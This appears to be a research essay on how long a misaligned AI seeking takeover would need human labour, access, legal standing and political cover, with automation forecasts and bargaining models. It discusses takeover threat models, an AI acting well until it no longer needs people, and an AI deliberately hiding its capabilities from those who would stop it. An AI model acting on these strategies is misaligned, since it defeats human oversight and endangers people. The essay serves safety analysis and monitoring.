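The second step is harder to compare. A company executive who gave an AI a secret loyalty would need help from staff or other AIs, and would leave training records that someone might find years later. A misaligned AI could get its goals by accident, without any conspirator who might later confess. But it would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible first, because a large research effort can prepare an AI for those tests in advance.

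Davidson expects a future army to contain hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than copies of one robot soldier. Contractors and security staff would review these systems, partly because they already worry about foreign spies. That may make it very difficult to design the army so that one person, or one AI, can ultimately control it.

A president can argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and can win that argument, but a misaligned AI holds no office and would need someone to make the case for it. That person might be a coup plotter. Forethought points out that plotters could use an AI they wrongly believed to be loyal, and hold power only until the AI took it from them. They would know they were overthrowing a government, but they would be unwitting helpers in the AI's plan, serving as its public face and pushing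 for obedient machines.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that this danger might deter plotters, since anyone who can hide a loyalty in an AI should wonder whether it has another hidden loyalty. Davidson agreed that fear of misalignment would make some plotters pause, but thought companies might still release their systems widely because they weren't worried enough.

Forethought proposes two rules that would preserve people's ability to refuse. The first would put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. This would also hinder a misaligned AI, as long as the weapons obeyed the officers. The second would ban such weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. This rule is weaker against a misaligned AI, because an AI that controlled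 the weapons could ignore the ban.

### What machines do in armies and governments now

Weapons that can fire without a person's command for each shot have existed for decades. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches them to automatic. Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar and dives at what it finds. In Ukraine, some drones can stay locked on a target that a pilot has chosen, even when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

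These machines automate a few seconds or hours of a soldier's work, but people still load, launch, transport and repair them. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Newer and smaller drones need far fewer, but an aircraft with no pilot on board still depends on people who could refuse to service it. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, but its soldiers steered them from a safe distance and still made the decisions.

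Governments have automated office work more than they have automated command. *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes an "agent-based state" in which AI takes over routine tasks. Citizens can already consult the ministry's assistant, Diia.AI, and get some services entirely through the chat.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services website, as a member of the cabinet. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders. Choosing who wins them is a real power over public money. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* contrasts Diella with earlier AI candidates and councillors, which were supposed to propose policies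 or track what voters wanted, and failed.

Diella does not seem to have that power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella, and made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

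In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders.

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI "will analyse risk", according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Diella's documented role was to introduce the system in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported. 24 Orë adds that Rama wants AI eventually to run the whole process and has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

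The start date is unclear. According to Koha Jonë, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected in October that AI would be used in procurement that autumn. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the minister's target as the autumn of "next year".

So far, Diella is close to the opposite of a human acting as the face of an AI, because Rama holds the authority and the avatar presents the government's plans. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a worry in neighbouring countries that politicians will use such avatars as scapegoats for unpopular decisions. The software's risk analysis may prove more important than Diella's title as minister, because if officials routinely reject the bids it flags, the AI will affect who gets public money even without the title.

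### States that stop needing their citizens

An AI might gain this kind of influence across a whole society without planning to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, but also because they need people to make the state work. They look at three contributions:

- Citizens pay taxes, so a government has a reason to keep them productive and educated.
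- Citizens staff the army and police, so a government can't mistreat the population too badly without risking mutiny.
- Citizens write, interpret and enforce the law, and use judgement when they apply it.

AI could weaken all three. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would lose less by neglecting everyone else. Automated police wouldn't mutiny, and could identify a protest movement before it grew. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems might become too complex for people to understand. Politicians could stay in office and elections could continue while AI systems made more and more of the decisions.

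Competition drives the process, because a country that kept people in these roles could fall behind one that did not. Officials also like AI because it is cheap and doesn't build up power of its own, though the second reason holds only if the AI is under control. A misaligned AI in this situation would need no knowing helpers and no coup, because everyone who handed it another task would have an ordinary reason for doing so.

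The evidence comes mainly from "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But the link between oil and dictatorship is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

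Taxes also show how early this process is, because the US government still depends heavily on people who earn wages. In 2024 it got more than four fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits.

Reliance on AI makes switching it off disruptive, which could protect a misaligned AI long before governments stopped needing people. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that an AI is plotting a takeover, that the takeover would do harm H, and that switching the AI off would do harm C. Switching it off is worthwhile when p × H > C, or p > C / H.

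| Reliance on the AI | Cost of switching it off | Harm from a takeover | Suspicion needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Moderate | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| High | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |

The numbers are invented. Someone who thinks a takeover could mean extinction would set H so high that even weak suspicion would justify a shutdown. Officials may reason differently, because they would have to answer immediately for closed hospitals and unpaid pensions, while nobody could see the disaster they had prevented. Even people who distrusted an AI would go along with it if it ran those services.

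OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July 2026 shows that an organisation can still tolerate this kind of disruption. But the shutdown mostly inconvenienced OpenAI's own researchers. A government that switched off the AI behind its tax and benefit systems would affect the whole country.

### Whether people would accept open AI rule

Most polls on AI measure trust in products rather than consent to being governed by AI. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

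In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people more directly whether they would support cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Of the Europeans surveyed, 51 percent were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, but 69 percent of British respondents were against. Three quarters of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60 percent of American respondents opposed it.

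That is more support than one might expect, but it is weak evidence that people would accept an AI government. Some respondents were probably expressing a low opinion of their politicians. A human majority could still outvote an AI with a few seats, and the question assumed a system working for the public. The poll is also five years old, and people now have far more experience of what AI can do. Together, these surveys suggest that in many countries, though not everywhere, a majority would oppose an AI that openly announced it was in charge.

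Coup research gives a reason not to rely on such survey answers in either direction. The political scientist who reviewed Singh's book for Good Authority had argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there rejected military rule. Singh replied by citing Mali, and the reviewer conceded that earlier opinions about army rule do not predict whether people will support a coup. People who tell a pollster that they oppose AI rule might still go to work after a takeover if everyone else did.

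An AI also wouldn't have to ask the public to accept its rule. It could leave a familiar government in place and influence the advice that government received. Whether people acquiesced would then depend on whether they noticed, and polls about open AI rule would hardly matter.

### Force without consent

Some people think an AI with overwhelming force could do without political cover. Others think power without consent is always fragile and always takes a lot of resources to maintain.

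Davidson describes a case in Ghana that supports the second view. Officers seized power, but the country was doing so badly, and so many groups were unhappy with them, that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the weapons but couldn't make the economy work without cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about taxes and public order, which rely on most people complying without being forced.

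Research on protest also supports this view. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, partly because soldiers and officials were more likely to change sides when protesters were peaceful. Chenoweth later found that success rates had fallen sharply since 2010, to below 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns.

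Myanmar's army shows how much control a regime can lose when it rules without public consent. It seized power in February 2021 and had aircraft and artillery that its opponents lacked, but by late 2024 it fully controlled only about a fifth of the country's territory, according to a BBC study. It still held the capital and most large cities, so the loss of public consent had not removed it from power.

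Force has also sometimes worked for years at a time. In 1944 about a quarter of Germany's workforce were foreign labourers and prisoners of war, most of them forced to be there. They kept factories running, but the system also needed guards, police and a German population that mostly cooperated.

A misaligned AI would differ from all these rulers in ways that favour the first view. Peaceful protesters can't persuade a robot to change sides. A strike would hurt the AI only if it needed the strikers, as the Ghanaian officers did. If machines did all the work, the AI wouldn't have to govern people at all, only stop them from wrecking its power stations and data centres.

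Guarding important sites takes much less force than ruling a population. At 20 guards per 1,000 residents, controlling the world's population would take more than 160 million soldiers or their robot equivalents. Guarding 10,000 important sites with 100 guards each would take one million. Power lines and pipelines would add to that number because they are long and easy to damage, but the total could still be far below what policing everyone would require.

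Consent therefore matters most while the AI still needs workers, and less as robots replace them. Early on, a public break with the population could leave the AI without electricity or spare parts, so it would have good reason to act through lawful officials and keep people satisfied. An AI that planned ahead might behave well only until it no longer needed people, in which case they could infer little from its good record in government about what it would do afterwards.

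## Combining the estimates and putting dates on them

How long a misaligned AI would need people's consent depends on when it stops needing their work. People also supply other things, which the AI could stop needing at different times and for different reasons.

In the table, S marks a published figure or simple arithmetic on one, and J marks a judgement. The column for knowing helpers assumes that nobody has yet exposed the AI.

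| Role | People needed now | Knowing helpers | What would end the need | Estimated dates | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing AI hardware | 250–940 per gigawatt at the data centre (S), plus power and fuel workers | None (J) | Data centres and power stations that run unattended | 2031–2060 (J) | Low |
| Making chips, machines and power stations | Tens of millions (S, a guess) | None (J) | General-purpose robots throughout the production chain | 2032–2076 (S) | Low |
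| Laboratory work | About 50 per laboratory (J) | None (J) | Robots that load and repair the equipment | 2029–2050 (J) | Low |
| Privileged access | One or two per permission (J) | None to two (J) | Owners giving the permission to AI agents | Under way at AI companies (S); 2028–2040 elsewhere (J) | Medium |
| Legal and financial standing | About one (J) | None (J) | A major legal system treating AI as a person | After 2030, perhaps never (J) | Medium |
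| Political cover: public face | One to three (J) | None (J) | A state letting AI hold office | After 2030, perhaps never (J) | Medium |
| Political cover: obedience | 1,500–3,000 to seize a government, about a million to hold a country of 50 million that resists (S) | None (J) | Machines that replace soldiers and police | 2031–2060 (J) | Low |

The range for making hardware runs from the earliest to the latest published median. The early dates in the judged ranges that depend on robots assume that good software arrives in 2028 and that the number of robots grows quickly afterwards. The late dates allow for the slower progress that Lee expects. Acquiescence has no row because people supply it by doing nothing. The dates for access describe ordinary organisations. Governments could keep people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons for much longer.

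The third column is almost all zeros, which means that a plan could work without anyone knowingly helping the AI. Some people might still guess what it was doing, and if its bid for control became public, everyone who kept working for it would count in that column.

### Why the rows do not add up

The rows count different things. A technician works all year, while an administrator might approve one request. One person can also fill several roles, and one role can often stand in for another:

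- Money buys labour. An AI with a company's bank account can hire electricians who have no interest in its goals.
- Access can replace money. An AI that already has permission to use an organisation's servers does not have to rent any.
- Force can replace consent. Germany's wartime factories ran partly on forced labour, though the guards also had to come from somewhere.

Suppose an AI wants to keep a data centre with 200 staff running. These are three invented ways of doing it:

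| Plan | People involved | Total | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 200 staff, 1 company director | 201 | Nobody |
| Use existing access | 200 staff, 1 administrator | 201 | Nobody, or the administrator |
| Coerce | 200 staff, 100 guards | 300 | Probably everyone |

Adding every role together gives 302 people, but none of the plans involves that number. It is better to list the people each plan would involve, count each person once, and compare the plans. The plan with the fewest people may not be the easiest to keep secret, so the analyst should compare the number of knowing helpers separately from the total.

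Substitution has limits. Money doesn't help much if only a few engineers understand a machine and none of them will take the job. Force requires soldiers or robots, so until machines can do the guarding, an AI that coerces some people needs other people to guard them.

A misaligned AI would be fully independent of people only once machines could fill every role it needs people for, so the date depends on the role that takes them longest to fill. That date is probably later than the median date for any single role. If machines had an even chance of filling each of three roles by 2036, and the chances were independent, they would have only a one in eight chance of filling all three by then. But better robots would help fill several roles at once, so the chance would be between one in eight and one in two.

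A takeover could succeed as soon as some mix of machines, unsuspecting employees and people acting under threat filled every role the plan required. It doesn't have to wait until machines can fill the role that takes longest to automate.

### Forecasts for desk work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

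Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

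A forecast that changed this much in three months could easily change again. But several of the group's methods, some of them simple extrapolations, give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, so the result doesn't depend on one complicated model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Its definition required a commercially available system that:

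- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives an overall chance of only about 40 percent by 2050, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century.

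Some of the gap comes from different definitions. An AI company could automate its own research years before a commercial system beat nearly all professionals in every occupation at a reasonable price. The panel also answered before METR made its estimate. The panel's median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The panel may therefore have been too cautious about the near future, but this is much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2050.

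Neither forecast covers physical work, so an AI could pass both milestones and still be unable to replace a broken pump. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Laborers and Movers* quotes a professional forecaster, Yann Riviere, who points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If the robots worked around the clock at half a person's speed, it would take about 4.7 million of them, nearly 90 times as many humanoids as makers delivered between the start of 2025 and September 2026.

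### Forecasts for physical work

Cotra and Lee give dates for self-sufficient AI, which would have to do all the physical work as well. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that it might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten, by early 2036. In Cotra and Lee, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance it never happens.

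Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the delay between AI knowing how to do the work and having the machines to do it. Cotra recalled during the debate that Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but not enough robot bodies. Lee thinks getting the machines could take decades. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She argues that AI companies are already eager to automate and could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to do so.

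Two milestones from Planned Obsolescence make other forecasts easier to compare. A sector reaches "parity" when losing its AI systems would slow it more than losing all its people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to the best computers.

Cotra's median forecast for parity in AI production is mid-2032, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood published a median of late 2034 for a slightly harder milestone that also covers winning wars. Both forecasts are older than METR's estimate about Anthropic.

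Parity in production would require machines that could run the whole chain alone, though less efficiently than with people. Cotra's 2032 date is therefore earlier than one would expect from her debate with Lee, where she put the chance of self-sufficiency within ten years at 50 percent. She may have changed her mind, or the definitions may differ in a way she has not explained.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Covers physical work? |
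|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Nearly all non-physical professional tasks, at a limited cost | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | Yes |
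| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and war | Median late 2034 | Yes |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 | Yes |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by about 2046, median about 2076 | Yes |

Redwood Research warns that subtracting one median from another usually overstates how long the physical stage would take. Suppose that automating desk work takes one, two or nine years, each equally likely, and that automating physical work then independently takes another one, two or nine years, with the same odds. Each stage has a median of two years, but the median for the two together is ten, because there is a better than even chance that at least one stage takes nine years. Subtracting the desk-work median from the combined median gives eight years for the physical stage, when its actual median is two.

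### Bargaining while the need lasts

During this delay, people have something the AI needs. In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI that cares nothing for people would give them at most 1 − θ of all resources in return, where θ is the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without them.

People lose out sooner if they need half of all resources to be as well off as before AI than if a tenfold rise in productivity has cut that share to a tenth.

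| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | Enough if people need half? | Enough if people need a tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 40% | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 5% | No | No |

People could also gain leverage by being able to damage the AI if bargaining failed. Mohseni calls this damage γ and measures it as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources. The most the AI would give rises to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.6, people who needed half of everything could still get it if they could destroy 20 percent of the AI's potential output. The AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so this wouldn't be a partnership. The leverage would shrink as the AI became more productive, since the same damage would be a smaller fraction of its output.

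An AI that depended completely on people could still leave them worse off. If its bargaining position were very strong, it might give them only enough to keep them working. If this took 20 percent of resources, but people needed 50 percent to be as well off as before, they would become poorer while still keeping the AI running.

The benefits also go only to people the AI can't replace. If any of several identical groups could supply what the AI needs, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would without a deal. On this reasoning, the engineers who service ASML's machines could bargain hard if they acted together.

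These results depend on several assumptions. For most of them, Mohseni treats humanity and AI as single parties and assumes that they compete for a fixed stock of resources. As AI becomes more capable, he assumes that it:

- depends less on people;
- loses a smaller share of its output in a conflict;
- can do more harm to people if bargaining fails;
- gains a stronger bargaining position.

None of this has to happen. An AI with limited goals, for example, might leave people alone once it had what it wanted. The partnership would then end, but people could be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni replies that an AI with goals it could never fully satisfy would want the land, energy and materials that people use, and could take them without a war by outbidding people.

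*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems bargain, plan or want anything. Families of systems that get copied more become more common, as in natural selection. Helping people uses resources that a family could have spent on copying itself, but it can work as insurance. If a failure hits the whole family at once, people may restore the systems that helped them and abandon the others.

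When people can tell the two apart perfectly and offer no reward except restoration, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour, within limits of 0 and 1:

helpful share = p / c − (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and h is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If p is 2 percent and c is 5 percent, the helpful share is 40 percent when the AI can't restore itself. It falls to 20 percent when h is 0.2, and to zero when h reaches about 0.41. The incentive to help also weakens when people make mistakes about which systems are helpful. With the same p and c, and h at zero, people would have to identify helpful systems correctly about 78 percent of the time for any helpful behaviour to survive.

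In this model too, people can lose their protection while AI still depends on them substantially. This could happen even without better technology, because a growing AI population would spread people's limited capacity for repairs more thinly. People might also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. But the model leaves out strategy, so it doesn't cover an AI that behaves well only because it is waiting. Neither model gives dates.

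### Two cases

The two cases below differ in how quickly robots follow once the software is good. Both assume that AI can do all remote work from the start of 2028, and that 100,000 humanoids are doing useful work by then. The second assumption is generous, given how few humanoids do useful work today.

| | Fast software, slow robots | Both fast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of working robots doubles every | 2 years | 1 year |
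| One million working robots | 2034 | 2031 |
| Ten million working robots | 2041 | 2034 |
| Need that most restricts a takeover | Political cover | Privileged access |
| Last need to end | Physical labour | Physical labour |

In the slow case, the AI could soon manage without many of the people who do its computer work. Agents would hold most ordinary permissions, one company director could provide legal standing, and scientists would no longer have to design experiments. But tens of millions of people would still have to mine, build and repair things.

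The AI could not force all those people to work, because the world would have only 200,000 working robots in 2030, too few to hold even one resisting country of 50 million. The AI would have to stay hidden, act through a government that people obeyed, or get human soldiers to enforce its orders. The need for political cover therefore limits a takeover most, while the need for physical labour delays the AI's full independence until at least 2041. People could use the AI's dependence on them as leverage for more than a decade, if they knew they needed to.

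If both are fast, the AI would have far less need to persuade workers. A million robots would exist by 2031 and ten million by 2034, or by late 2032 if the growth rate increased. Many companies and governments would own those robots, though, and the AI could use only the ones it controlled. Its main constraint would be getting privileged access, especially permission to command the robots or update their software. Chinese companies make most humanoids and American companies make many of the strongest models, so some of that access might have to come from a rival country. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the related possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to general AI but win the race to industrial dominance.

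In the fast case, physical labour would still be the last need to end, and chip-making would probably be among the hardest parts to automate. The remaining need for legal standing wouldn't delay independence, because an AI that could run everything with its own machines wouldn't need a lease. Self-copying biological machines could bring both dates forward. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts would push both dates back by about 20 years.

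### What to measure

Cotra proposes mapping the whole AI production chain, recording what people and robots do at each stage. The map would show how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems, and how many people could die without affecting those systems. Repeating the exercise every year would show how fast the number of people needed was falling. She suggests starting by finding out how automated TSMC is.

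Such a map would be the best single measure of dependence on physical labour, but it could mislead. A factory that outsourced its repairs would appear to need fewer people. Electricity workers also serve everyone else, so the total would depend on how much of their work the analyst counted. And an average would hide any small supplier whose staff nobody could replace. The map should therefore record, for each site, how long it could run with nobody there and how long it would take to train a replacement crew.

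Other measurements cover needs that the map would miss or give earlier warning:

| Measurement | What would suggest less dependence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids produced each year | Sustained growth from a large base | Buyers may want them for shows or research |
| Quality of robot hands | Steady improvement on varied tasks | A good hand may be too fragile for daily work |
| Robot price and repair costs | Both fall quickly | Subsidies can lower prices without lowering costs |
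| How often a person has to step in | Days or weeks between interventions | Easy, repeated tasks make robots look reliable |
| Accounts with special rights that agents hold | A rising share, with fewer human approvals | People may approve everything without looking |
| Soldiers per armed drone or vehicle | A fall across repair and transport as well as piloting | Contractors may do the work instead |
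| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Rapid acceleration | It measures desk work |

Extrapolating growth in the number of humanoids requires particular caution. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. The trend is still some evidence about future growth, because the number of humanoids is growing faster than the numbers of many other products did at a similar stage.

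Cotra and Lee would also interpret the same robot figures differently. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines still needed people to work beside them. Cotra would count any kind of robot that took over more of the production chain, so tracking only humanoids could miss the change she expects. But a count of all robots could lead an analyst to conclude that machines no longer needed people when they still relied on human helpers, as Lee describes.

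The moment when machines can first manage without people could pass unnoticed. Planned Obsolescence observes that nobody would hand a whole sector to machines that could barely run it, because people would still run it far better. Owners could test whether machines can manage alone by running a single site without staff for a week, with a crew waiting outside. A successful test would show that the site could handle ordinary faults, but not that it could replace its own worn-out machines.

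An AI could also have a reason to distort some measurements. In Mohseni's model, if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI hides its ability whenever the expected benefit of being allowed to continue exceeds what it loses by hiding. This applies even to an AI that cares about people, so hiding would not prove hostility. Mohseni recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability. An AI can deliberately fail a test of its skills, but faking the number of people who come to work at a power station each day would be harder.
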